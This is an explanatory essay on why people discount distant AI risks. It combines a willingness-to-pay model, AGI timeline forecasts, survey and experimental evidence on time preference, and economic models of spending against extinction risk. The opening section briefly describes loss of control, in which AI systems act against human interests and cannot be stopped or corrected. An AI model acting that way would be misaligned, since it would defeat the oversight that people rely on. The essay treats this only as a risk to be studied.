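# Why people discount long-run AI risks: delay, expected personal exposure and the hope of private protection

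## What goes into a person's judgement of a distant AI risk

A long-run AI risk is a possible serious harm from artificial intelligence that people expect years or decades from now, whatever its probability. Many people think AI may do serious harm to society but expect less of that harm to reach them personally, and they may give little for measures that would help only later. This is usually called discounting, which means giving a future harm less weight than present concerns. Several different beliefs can lead to the same discount, and a little algebra helps distinguish them.

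Three harms serve as examples. The first is a lasting loss of work, in which AI systems take over paid tasks faster than new jobs appear and many people never earn as much again. The second is a failure of shared infrastructure, in which attacks run by AI systems bring down a power grid or a payment network. The third is a loss of human control over AI, in which systems act against human interests and nobody can stop or correct them.

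All of these are systemic harms, meaning that they work through shared institutions or infrastructure rather than a person's own use of AI. Someone who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot could have avoided the harm by not asking, but someone who has never used a chatbot still loses power when the grid fails. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 academic documents and sorts the risks in them into 13 categories. It puts loss of work under "Economy", attacks on infrastructure under "Security" and loss of control under "Control". It uses the definition in the European Union's AI Act, which is mainly about scale and covers risks with significant effects on public health, safety or society as a whole that can spread widely. The review only describes what academics have written about and is not evidence that any of these harms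 is likely.

### What a self-interested person would pay

Suppose that a government proposes a safety measure, and take a person who cares only about their own losses. Economists call the most that a person would give up for a stated reduction in risk their willingness to pay. In a simple model it is

D(t) × p × e × (1 − s) × L × r

where

- L is the loss, in money, to someone whom the harm reaches and who has no protection;
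- s is the shielding expectation, the share of that loss that the person expects to avoid by their own means, such as savings, skills or moving away;
- e is expected personal exposure, or how likely the person thinks it is that the harm will reach them if it occurs;
- p is the probability that the harm occurs if nobody takes the measure;
- r is the proportion by which the measure cuts p;
- D(t) is the discount factor, the weight that the person gives today to a loss t years away. With a constant yearly discount rate d, it equals 1/(1 + d)^t.

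The numbers in this example are invented to show how the factors combine. A person could lose $1,000,000 but expects to shield half of it, leaving $500,000 at risk. They think the harm, if it occurred, would have a 50% chance of reaching them, so it would cost them $250,000 on average. The harm has a 10% probability of occurring, so their expected loss is $25,000. A measure that cuts that probability by a fifth would save them $5,000 on average. But the saving is 20 years away, and at a discount rate of 3% a year, a dollar then is worth about 55 cents now. The person would therefore pay at most about $2,770 for the measure today.

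If the same person comes to believe that they can shield themselves from 90% of the loss, the figure drops to about $550. If the harm is 5 years away instead of 20, it rises to about $4,310. Going from 50% to 90% shielding cuts the remaining loss to a fifth of what it was, and at 3% a year it would take another 54 years of delay to have the same effect. Delay matters more at a higher discount rate. At 10% a year, the original 20 years alone would reduce $5,000 to about $740.

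Because the terms multiply, modest doubts about each one can greatly reduce the sum. A person who halves p, e, r and the unshielded share of the loss ends with a sixteenth of the original amount, about $170, without dismissing the risk on any single point.

The model omits concern about children or strangers and the extra weight that many people put on a ruinous loss. It is not meant to imply that people actually multiply six numbers in their heads. It also treats the terms as separate, although the kind of harm often links them. If loss of control over AI meant human extinction, e would be 1 and s would be 0 for everyone. With loss of work, both depend heavily on a person's occupation and wealth.

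### Paying together and acting alone

The 20% cut in the worked case makes sense only for a measure that everyone pays for. If 100 million people each pay a $1,000 tax to fund a programme that cuts p by 20%, the person in the example pays $1,000 for something worth $2,770 to them. Now suppose a charity runs the same programme and asks the same people to give $1,000 each. If every gift contributes equally, one gift provides a hundred-millionth of the cut in p, which is worth about three thousandths of a cent to the giver. Other people's gifts protect that person whether or not they give.

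Free-riding means enjoying protection that others pay for without contributing. A purely self-interested person would vote for the tax but refuse to make the gift, with the same beliefs about AI. Refusing to donate or spend evenings campaigning is therefore weak evidence that someone doubts the risk or cares little about the future. The person may also spend the $1,000 on protecting only themselves, which raises s and makes the public programme worth less to them.

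Harms without a clear culprit make this problem worse. In *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019) argue that nobody can trace systemic AI risks to individual actions, that people give more weight to a system's obvious benefits than to its opaque harms, and that widely spread responsibility makes rules hard to write and enforce. In their medical example, a study showing that antibiotics relieve a disease's symptoms helps patients, but publishing it could increase antibiotic use and therefore resistance, even though no one has behaved badly. They discuss companies and regulators and present no data, so it remains open how much this affects ordinary people. Their argument extends easily enough to individuals, though, because when everyone contributes a little to a harm, one person's restraint achieves almost nothing.

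### Forecasters disagree about the delay

The worked case uses 20 years, but it could as well have used 2 or 70. Forecasters mostly predict when AI will reach some level of ability, and people have to infer the date of any harm from those predictions, which themselves differ by decades.

Some of the later forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) come from a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports both groups' answers from April and May of that year. Under the institute's demanding definition of AGI, a commercially available system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical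 occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, gives much earlier dates. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

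These dates rested largely on one trend, the growing length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, which measures that trend, had already objected to the way the group's model used it. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing a single parameter, which governs whether the trend speeds up, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In August the AI Futures Project acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in the method and added two others, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which is somewhat reassuring, but the same few people chose the parameters for each and acknowledged that a subconscious pull towards their existing views might have affected their choices. Kokotajlo also made a cruder estimate, in which the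 automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and in early 2028 if it continued at 60%. Brendan Halstead, the third author, was more cautious, giving a 60% chance that it would arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

Less than three months later the group changed its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect an AI in 2027 that could replace a company's human AI researchers, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. The main reason was METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given that less than a 4% chance. They published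 the update quickly and warn of possible modelling errors.

Different definitions explain part of the gap between the panel and the group. The group was forecasting the automation of coding inside an AI company, while the panel was judging the automation of every desk job, with a price limit and a requirement that other experts agree. The group also forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. But automating all white-collar work is about as demanding as the institute's AGI, and the two are still many years apart on that.

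Recent track records give some support to the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts less so. In a small example from the institute's own survey, respondents' median guesses for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 were between 3 and 4 hours, and a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. However, the AI Futures Project judged in August that progress had been roughly 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Eighteen months of forecasting results is also weak evidence for deciding between 2028 and 2050.

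The wording of a question alone can move forecasts about AI by more than half a century. In December 2024, AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, questioned people who had published at leading venues and analysed answers from 1,580 of them. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but that every occupation would be automated only by 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the difference.

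Counting from 2026, with the rest of the worked case unchanged, willingness to pay is about $4,710 for a harm in 2028, $2,460 for one in 2050 and $600 for one in 2098. At a 3% discount rate, then, disagreement over whether the harm will come in 2028 or 2050 changes the figure by less than a factor of two. Uncertainty about the date also raises the figure slightly. If the harm is equally likely to come in 5 years or in 35, the average delay is still 20 years, but the person would pay about $3,050, because having the harm come 15 years earlier raises the figure more than having it come 15 years later lowers it.

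AI could also cause major harm before AGI arrives. An attack on a power grid, for example, does not require a machine that can do every office job. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050, though the panel's earlier answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by then (80% times one half, a rough product of medians).

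### Four meanings of "discounting"

When somebody offers little to reduce a distant AI risk, they may be impatient, so that 20 years of delay makes almost any loss look small. They may not believe that the harm will happen. They may expect to be safe themselves, because it will hit others or because they can protect themselves. Or they may accept all of it and distrust the remedy. Each belief sits in a different term of the model, and any of them can bring the $2,770 of the worked case down to about $550:

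| What the person thinks | Term | Worked case | Changed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later losses matter much less | discount rate | 3% a year | 11.6% a year |
| It probably won't happen | p | 10% | 2% |
| It will hit other people | e | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| I can protect myself | s | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The measure won't do much | r | 20% | 4% |

A pollster who asked these five people only for an amount would record the same answer five times.

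Disbelief and delay are especially easy to confuse, and few surveys ask about them separately. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) did so in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, a survey of 1,026 people in Sweden in 2024. They asked whether AI would lead to a given change, then asked those who said yes when they expected it. For a very large rise in unemployment, 59% said it would not happen and most of the rest expected it within ten years, so disbelief was common but few people expected a long delay. For superintelligent machines beyond human control, 66% said they would not happen, and about a third of those who said they would placed them more than 20 years away. The yes-or-no format exaggerates disbelief, since a person who sees a 30% chance of mass unemployment, which is a large probability, would reasonably tick "will not". Only a quarter of those invited took part.

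Another way to tell the beliefs apart is to change one term and see how each person's figure changes. Suppose all five people in the table learn that the harm is 5 years away instead of 20. The impatient person's figure rises from about $550 to about $2,880. The other four discount at only 3%, so their figures rise to about $860.

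## How delay lowers the weight people give to a future harm

The worked case marked every loss down by 3% for each year of delay. Economists call this exponential discounting: the factor 1/(1 + d)^t takes the same percentage off whatever weight remains each year. People rarely behave like that. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, note that experiments with money had repeatedly contradicted a constant rate, because people discount steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. Hyperbolic discounting describes this pattern. In its simplest form the factor is

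D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where k sets how steep the curve is at the start. The weight falls at a rate of k/(1 + kt), which shrinks as t grows.

The table applies both formulas to the measure in the worked case, which would save the person $5,000 on average. Each k is set so that the hyperbolic curve gives the same value at 20 years as the exponential curve listed above it.

| | Harm in 5 years | In 20 years | In 50 years |
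|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 3% a year | $4,310 | $2,770 | $1,140 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.0403 | $4,160 | $2,770 | $1,660 |
| Exponential, 10% a year | $3,100 | $740 | $43 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.286 | $2,060 | $740 | $330 |

The choice of discounting formula makes little difference for a patient person, but for an impatient one it changes the value of preventing a harm 50 years away by a factor of almost eight. The hyperbolic discounter places the higher value on prevention. The distinctive feature of hyperbolic discounting is that people change their minds as time passes, not that they care little about the distant future.

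Suppose a harm is 15 years away and a safety measure takes ten years to work, so a person must pay for it within the next five. The measure costs $1,000 and would save them $2,500 when the harm comes. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.2. Today the $2,500 is worth $625 to them, so they won't pay $1,000 now. But paying $1,000 in five years feels like paying only $500 today, which is less than $625, so they sincerely plan to pay then. Five years later, the $1,000 is due immediately and counts in full, while the benefit, still ten years away, is worth only $833 to them, so they refuse again. They would become willing to pay seven and a half years before the harm, which is too late for a measure that takes ten years to work.

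An exponential discounter may also prefer paying in five years to paying now, but will pay when the five years are up, because as time passes the weights of the cost and the benefit grow by the same factor.

Estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which the average rate was about 33% a year, and contrasts it with the roughly 5% that economists use in models of whole economies. At 5%, preventing the harm 20 years away is worth about $1,880 to the person in the worked case, compared with $17 at 33%. Measured rates are hard to interpret partly because they reflect every reason a person might have for giving less weight to something later, not only impatience.

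### Impatience and its lookalikes

Pure time preference is the part of the discount rate due to delay alone. Someone with a positive pure time preference would rather suffer a loss in 20 years than in 10, even if it were certain and would hurt as much either way.

A person without a trace of this can still produce the same numbers. Suppose that they think there is a chance q each year that something will cancel the benefit of the measure, and that ρ is their pure time preference. The weight they give to a benefit t years away is then

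((1 − q)/(1 + ρ))^t

If ρ is zero and q is 2.9%, the weight after 20 years is 0.55, and the person offers $2,770, the same as someone who discounts at 3% out of impatience. The 2.9% could be the chance that the danger disappears on its own, that the person dies, or that a later government abandons the programme. These explanations call for different responses. A legal guarantee that the programme will survive the next election might persuade someone who distrusts governments, but it would not persuade someone who is impatient.

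In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), Jacobs and Matthews tested explanations for resistance to policies that pay off late. In 2008 they showed Americans a short brief warning that Social Security, the US public pension programme, would run short of money and then need large tax rises and benefit cuts. A reform would prevent this through smaller tax rises and cuts that began at once. Jacobs and Matthews randomly varied how soon the shortfall would come. Their later summary, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), reports that support for the reform was nearly 20% higher when the shortfall was 5 years away than when it was 40 years away.

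Jacobs and Matthews's conference paper *Does Timing Matter?* (2008) reports the first wave in detail, with 1,067 respondents. On a 0-to-1 scale, moving the shortfall from 40 years away to 5 raised average support by 0.10, about as much as having a college degree did. The true effect of a 35-year difference may be larger, because the people who read "40 years" did not fully believe it. When asked afterwards, their median guess was 20 years. Offering bigger benefits for a longer wait had no detectable effect on support, although a careful investor would have demanded them.

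The effect of delay depended on whether people trusted the government with money. Respondents who thought it wastes a lot of taxes were 18 points less willing, on a 100-point scale, to pay for the reform when the benefit was 40 years away than when it was 5. Among those with more trust, the timing had no detectable effect. In the full study, telling people the reform was a "simple matter of bookkeeping" also shrank the effect of delay. Jacobs and Matthews conclude that the bias towards the present comes largely from uncertainty about whether the policy will work and whether politicians will stick to it. They found little sign that people were impatient or worried about dying before the benefits arrived.

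The evidence that distrust of government makes people sensitive to delay is stronger than the evidence that impatience does not, but both have limits. Researchers can't assign trust at random, so people who distrust the government may differ in other ways that make them sensitive to delay. In the first wave, the standard survey scale for political trust made no difference, and the pattern appeared clearly only with a single question about waste and a single question about willingness to pay. The reassurance also had no detectable effect in that wave, and later experiments have not always found that trust matters in this way. Jacobs and Matthews looked for impatience indirectly, through traits such as age that tend to go with it and through the reasons people gave. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* warns that even the standard direct measures tend to confuse attitudes to time with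 attitudes to risk, so a weak measure could easily miss real impatience.

This evidence concerns a pension shortfall, not AI. The shortfall is a familiar problem with a fairly predictable date, and respondents were considering a specific plan. Still, the reason they gave for holding back applies at least as well to a rule on AI development that would have to survive several changes of government before it prevented anything. In the worked case, doubts like theirs would lower r, the effect of the measure, and lower it further for every year of delay.

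### Whose future people discount

The person in the worked case pays to avoid a loss of their own. That is unrealistic when the delay is long enough, because a 60-year-old thinking about a harm 50 years away is thinking almost entirely about other people. In *Valuing future life and future lives*, Frederick (2006) distinguishes discounting one's own future utility, the economists' word for well-being, from discounting the utility of people who will be alive later. He also distinguishes both from cases in which a future event brings less utility. For example, a worker who will have retired by the time AI takes over their occupation may care less about it because they have less to lose, not because they are impatient.

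Some philosophers doubt that the line between oneself and others is so firm. Frederick's dissertation, *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity*, discusses the view that no enduring self connects the stages of a life, so neglecting oneself at 80 is much like neglecting a stranger. Even so, finding out how people weigh the lives of strangers requires asking about strangers, not just about people's own savings.

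In telephone surveys in 1990 and 1991, Cropper and colleagues asked about 3,000 American households to choose between saving lives now and saving lives later. In a typical question, pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now. Two programmes were equally expensive, and the government could afford either to save the 100 now or to save the 200 later. A follow-up question made the rejected programme more attractive. By varying the numbers, they could estimate how many later lives the median respondent treated as equal to one life today.

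| Delay | Later lives equal to one life now | Implied yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | 44 | 3.8% |

The discount rate falls steadily with delay, as hyperbolic discounting predicts, though no simple curve fits well. If the rate is assumed to be inversely proportional to the delay, the result is 13 lives at 25 years and 23 at 50, about twice the medians. Over five years, people discounted lives almost as steeply as money, for which the median rate was 20%. Respondents also disagreed widely. About 38% would rather save 100 people today than 4,000 in 25 years, while about 10% would rather save fewer people later than more people now.

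Respondents' own explanations suggest that this is only partly indifference to future generations. Cropper and colleagues asked people who always chose to save lives now to explain their choice. In the Washington survey, which used delays of 25 and 50 years, 31% said technological progress would provide other ways to save people in the future, and another 15% said the future is uncertain. Both groups were doubting the question's premise. About 32% said one should live day by day, which sounds much more like pure time preference.

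Self-interest seems to have played a small part. Only 7% of the same group said that the life they saved might be their own or a relative's. Respondents in the national survey who had considered the effects on themselves and their families were no more likely to choose the programme that saved lives now. But when the delay was 25 years or longer, discount rates rose by about 0.7 percentage points for every ten years of age, and were about 1.5 points higher among parents with children at home. Cropper and colleagues suggest that parents want to protect their children while they are young, and that in 25 years those children will be adults who can look after themselves.

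Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, tested whether the wording of the questions produced this result. He gave 401 people different versions of a survey about present and future lives, and the preference he inferred from their answers varied dramatically with the version. Many of the formats showed no preference for people alive now over future generations. He attributes the variation to whether the way of asking brings certain considerations, such as uncertainty, to mind. This fits the reasons Cropper and colleagues collected, since someone choosing between two programmes can easily wonder whether the later one will be needed.

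The two studies do not give a reliable estimate of how much people discount the lives of others purely because those lives are in the future. A survey that asks people to choose between an AI safety programme that helps now and one that helps in 2060 would have the same weakness, probably to a greater degree, because respondents' answers would also depend on their guesses about what AI will be able to do by then.

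### When the harm is extinction

A harm that might end humanity affects discounting in a way that losing a job does not, because it threatens the future in which any benefit would arrive. The economists Growiec and Prettner model this effect and, to isolate it, assume that people have no pure time preference.

They begin with a selfish person who faces two dangers in every period. One is the person's own death, with probability m, and the other is human extinction, with probability M. Both probabilities stay the same for ever, so that in this model nobody ages. To enjoy anything t periods from now, the person must escape both dangers t times, which gives a discount factor of

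(1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t

For small risks, the discount rate is roughly m + M, because a selfish person has no reason to care which of the two risks kills them.

Growiec and Prettner consider someone who values the well-being of their whole line of descendants, counting each generation equally. With a birth rate b and a death rate m, the family's size changes by a factor of (1 + b)(1 − m) each period. Multiplying this by the chance that humanity survives the period, 1 − M, gives a discount factor of (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b). If births replace deaths, the last two terms cancel, leaving 1 − M.

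Growiec and Prettner describe having children as a hedge against individual mortality (m). A person who saves for the future may die before enjoying the savings, but a descendant will enjoy them instead, which this person values just as much. In another version of their model, people value descendants only in proportion to shared genes. Since a child carries about half of a parent's genes, replacement then makes up for only part of the loss, and the factor becomes (1 − M)(1 − m)^(1 − α), where α is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much of the genome each birth passes on. Extinction risk (M) counts in full in every version because extinction removes the descendants too.

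In a hypothetical example where m is 1% a year and M is 0.1%, the selfish person gives a benefit 50 years away a weight of 0.58, and the person who cares about a constant line of descendants gives it 0.95. If M rises to 1%, the weights fall to 0.37 and 0.61. Both people then find anything that costs money now and brings benefits later less attractive. Growiec and Prettner argue that this includes spending to prevent extinction, so the more seriously people take the threat, the less they will want to invest against it. Their one exception is that people may approve a measure if they believe it would lower the risk.

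That exception covers most of what people would call prevention. A seawall or a pension fund loses value when extinction becomes more likely because it does nothing to prevent extinction. A measure that reduces M, by contrast, raises the discount factor and so makes everything that comes later worth more. Whether a greater threat raises or lowers the value of such a measure depends on further assumptions, which can be tested with the model's formulas.

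Suppose every year of existence is equally good, so the value of the future is the expected number of years in it. This number is 1/M for a person who cares about a constant line of descendants and roughly 1/(m + M) for a selfish person, where m is again 1%. The table shows how many expected years a measure adds when the threat is small and when it is ten times greater.

| What the measure does | Whose years count | M = 0.2% a year | M = 2% a year |
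|---|---|---|---|
| Halves M for ever | Line of descendants | 500 | 50 |
| Halves M for ever | Selfish person | 7.5 | 17 |
| Halves M for 20 years, after which M is 0.2% in any case | Line of descendants | 10 | 77 |

The paradox appears in the top row. When the danger is 2% a year and never ends, halving it still leaves humanity with only a century on average, so there is less future to save. The paradox disappears for the selfish person, whose lifespan limits what they could gain from a very safe world. It also disappears if the danger is temporary, because a measure that gets humanity through 20 dangerous years gives it a long and fairly safe future. Someone who thinks AI risk is concentrated in the next few decades should therefore be willing to pay more for prevention as the risk grows.

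If a measure lowers M by a fixed 0.1 percentage points for ever instead of halving it, even the selfish person gains less when the threat is greater, about 1 year instead of 7.5. The model therefore implies quite generally that extinction risk makes people less willing to invest in ordinary long-term projects. In the model, the risk also makes them less willing to prevent extinction only if the danger lasts indefinitely and they care about their descendants, or if the measure achieves the same small absolute reduction however great the danger.

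The date of extinction must also be uncertain for the risk to make people more impatient. Growiec and Prettner show that if everyone knew exactly when humanity would end, people would discount the years before that date only for their own mortality. The added impatience comes from the possibility that any given year could be the last. They also point out that people decide based on their belief about M, which is highly subjective because extinction has never happened. They offer no data on whether people with higher estimates are more impatient. None of this impatience is pure time preference, since a person in the model would willingly wait for any benefit that was sure to arrive.

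### Harm that builds up slowly

Delay can also weaken cooperation when nobody has to wait. Egberts, Engel and Fairfield (2024) showed this in *Out of Sight is Out of Mind?*, a laboratory experiment in Bonn with 252 participants, most of them students. They were interested in harms such as the loss of privacy, where each person gains at once from sharing data and everyone suffers later as companies learn to predict and exploit people's behaviour.

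In the main version, groups of four played 20 rounds, and each player could claim up to 15 points per round. A point earned the player 9 cents after costs but eventually took 3 cents from every member of the group, including the player. Claiming a point therefore left the player 6 cents better off and the group as a whole 3 cents worse off. In half of the groups, 2.7 of those 3 cents were deducted in the same round. In the other half, only 0.3 cents were deducted in that round, and the rest followed gradually. At the end, Egberts and colleagues deducted any remaining damage, so a point cost the same in both halves. Everyone was paid at the end of the session, so impatience could not explain any difference between the two halves.

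If all four players claimed the maximum, they would lose money in the first round when the harm came quickly, but would keep making money until round 13 when it came slowly. Players in the slow groups claimed about 1.2 points more per round on average, a difference that could be due to chance. But their claims grew by about 0.30 points a round, compared with 0.24 in the fast groups, and this difference was statistically significant. Cooperation thus deteriorated sooner when the harm was slow, but the evidence is not robust, because the difference in growth was no longer significant when Egberts and colleagues allowed for a curved trend over the rounds.

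Egberts and colleagues think people were reacting to losses they had felt. In the round after a player first lost money, claims dropped by about 2.2 points, and they stayed noticeably lower for three more rounds. When harm was slow, players felt these losses later. Poor foresight seemed a less likely explanation, because every player had to answer questions before the game that required calculating the long-run damage correctly. The time players took on those questions, used as a measure of understanding, did not predict how they behaved in groups.

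The drop after a first loss is large and plausible, but there is less evidence that it explains the effect of delay. When Egberts and colleagues adjusted for losses, the average difference between the slow and fast groups fell only from 1.22 points to 1.17. The significant difference was in how fast claims grew, and their analysis of losses did not include growth.

Another part of the experiment suggests that foresight did matter. Sixty participants played alone with three computer players that copied their previous choice, so claiming points harmed no real person and wasn't worthwhile until the last round. Only 15 found the best strategy. Slow harm increased the growth of their claims more than it did in the groups, and they showed no similar drop after a first loss. The larger effect surprised Egberts and colleagues, who don't explain it.

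Laboratory games about climate change have given mixed results on how people weigh future damage. In one, delaying the damage by two rounds had no significant effect on cooperation overall, but harmful choices increased over time. In another, players who knew that the damage from their emissions would persist in every later round emitted less at the start.

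## What a self-interested person would pay to lower the risk

In a catastrophe that kills everyone, expected personal exposure (e) is 1 and the shielding expectation (s) is 0. Even selfish people then have their own lives at stake, and a life is usually given a high monetary value. The most serious counterargument is that AI could lengthen lives so much that even a selfish person who values their life highly should be willing to run the risk.

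### The price of a small risk of death

Economists price the risk of death using the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people give up for small cuts in that risk. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The figure describes trade-offs over small risks, not what anyone would pay to avoid certain death. US government agencies routinely use values of about $10 million or more when they set safety policy, as the Stanford economist Jones (2025) notes in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*

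If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of US GDP per person, about $85,000, because it protects all the years a person has left, perhaps 40. The payment can be spread out, so if the danger will come once in the next 10 to 20 years, avoiding that 1% risk could justify paying 5–10% of income every year until then.

Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He admits that the analogy is limited and sees little reason to think 4% was the right amount. He and two colleagues had earlier calculated that avoiding a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44% would be worth 28% of GDP.

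Suppose the worked case instead involves a risk to life, with a loss of $10 million rather than $1 million and a probability of 1% rather than 10%, and nobody can escape or shield any of the loss. A measure that cuts this risk by a fifth is then worth about $11,070 today, four times the original $2,770, even though the harm is still 20 years away. A 40-year-old might have only half as many years left to lose by then, which would lower the figure to about $5,540.

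### How much everyone should spend together

These sums are worth paying only if the spending works. Jones therefore models a representative person who makes the same choice as everyone else. Over a period of about ten years, this person divides their income y between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk. At the end of the period, humanity dies out with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

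u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the utility of consuming c, V is the utility of the rest of the person's life if humanity survives, and β is the discount factor for one period. Jones discounts by only 1% a year and gives future generations no weight in his main case.

Spending one more dollar on safety costs the person u′(c), the utility of the last dollar consumed. It also lowers the risk by −δ′(x), and avoiding that much risk is worth −δ′(x) × β × V. If the benefit exceeds the cost, the person should spend more, so at the best level of spending the two are equal:

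u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives the ratio of safety spending to consumption:

x/c = η × δ × βV/(u′(c) × c)

where

- η is the effectiveness of spending, or the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1% more. Jones considers 0.01 a plausible minimum;
- δ is the risk, for which he uses 1%;
- βV/(u′(c) × c) is the value of the person's future life, measured in years of consumption. Dividing $10 million by average yearly consumption of $56,000 gives about 180.

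Even with a low guess about effectiveness, a selfish population should spend almost 2% of GDP to reduce the risk, since 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

For his main estimates, Jones assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, with each dollar removing less than the one before. He also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The table gives the best level of spending under these assumptions. The last two rows apply his equation to higher risks, because a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers found median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

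| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year for ten years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | nothing |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 5% | about 33% |
| 10% | about 40% |

Spending nothing is best when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar buys about $3 worth when the risk is 1%, but only 30 cents' worth when the risk is 0.1%. If the risk is 1% but spending can remove only a tenth of it, the first dollar buys 60 cents' worth, and the person should again spend nothing. The exact solution puts the break-even risk at about 0.24%. The best amount therefore rises from zero to more than 8% of GDP as the risk goes from about a quarter of a percent to half a percent, and few people could claim to tell those two risks apart.

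A longer delay lowers the best yearly share but raises total spending. If the danger is 20 years away instead of 10, the share falls from 15.8% to 10.2%, but people pay it for twice as long. Halving the value of a life to $5 million lowers the share to 8.3%. Counting future generations as one additional population the size of today's raises the share to 29.5%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk at random between 0% and 2% and varying the other main assumptions. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in one-third. These proportions reflect the ranges he chose, since nobody has measured how much extinction risk a given amount of money removes. His draft, which he marks as preliminary, also doesn't limit how fast a country could usefully spend such sums. Spending 15.8% of GDP would come to about $13,400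 per American every year.

Jones's result applies to a tax that everyone pays, not to a lone donor. Self-interest doesn't easily explain opposition to such a tax, at least among people who think the risk is 1% and the money would do some good.

### Without counting future generations

One common explanation for the neglect of extinction risk is that most of the people who would lose from it haven't been born. Longtermists, who hold that the effects of today's actions on the distant future matter enormously, often argue for prevention on behalf of those people. But in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which Jones cites, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify heavy spending on prevention even if it gives future generations no weight.

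If a programme lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would prevent 340,000 expected deaths among about 340 million Americans. At $10 million per death prevented, that is worth $3.4 trillion, and a government that judged the programme as it judges other safety measures would approve it at any lower cost. Officials could still refuse if they doubted that the programme would lower the risk by that much, but they could not refuse on the grounds that they represent only people alive now, because the calculation counts no one else.

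### Large risks and great wealth

The value of a statistical life becomes harder to apply as the risk grows. Multiplying it by a 10% risk gives $1 million per person, which most people could never pay. How much they would give up depends on how quickly each further cut in consumption becomes more painful. Economists call this the curvature of utility and often describe it with a number θ. When θ is 0, an extra dollar is equally valuable at any level of consumption. If someone's consumption halves, an extra dollar becomes twice as valuable to them when θ is 1 and four times as valuable when θ is 2, the value Jones uses.

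The next table shows the share of consumption that a person would give up for ten years to remove the risk entirely, if their future life is worth 120 years of consumption. That is roughly Jones's figure after allowing for ten years of ageing and discounting.

| Curvature (θ) | To remove a 1% risk | To remove a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | more than they have |
| 1 | 11% | 70% |
| 2 | 11% | 55% |
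| 3 | 10% | 46% |

When the risk is small, the curvature of a person's utility function barely affects how much they would pay to lower it, because they give up too little to feel much poorer. At a 10% risk, curvature matters a lot, but even someone with strongly curved utility would give up almost half of their consumption.

Curvature also affects how much risk people should accept in return for AI's benefits. Growiec and Prettner weigh those benefits against catastrophe in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Suppose AI would make everyone ten times richer for the rest of their lives without making anyone live longer. If a year of life is worth 4.5 times a year's consumption (equivalent to valuing 40 years of life at $10 million), a selfish person with θ = 1 would accept up to a 34% risk of immediate death in exchange. With θ = 2, they would accept at most 17%, and even unlimited wealth would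 raise that only to 18%, because more money adds little once they can buy nearly everything they want.

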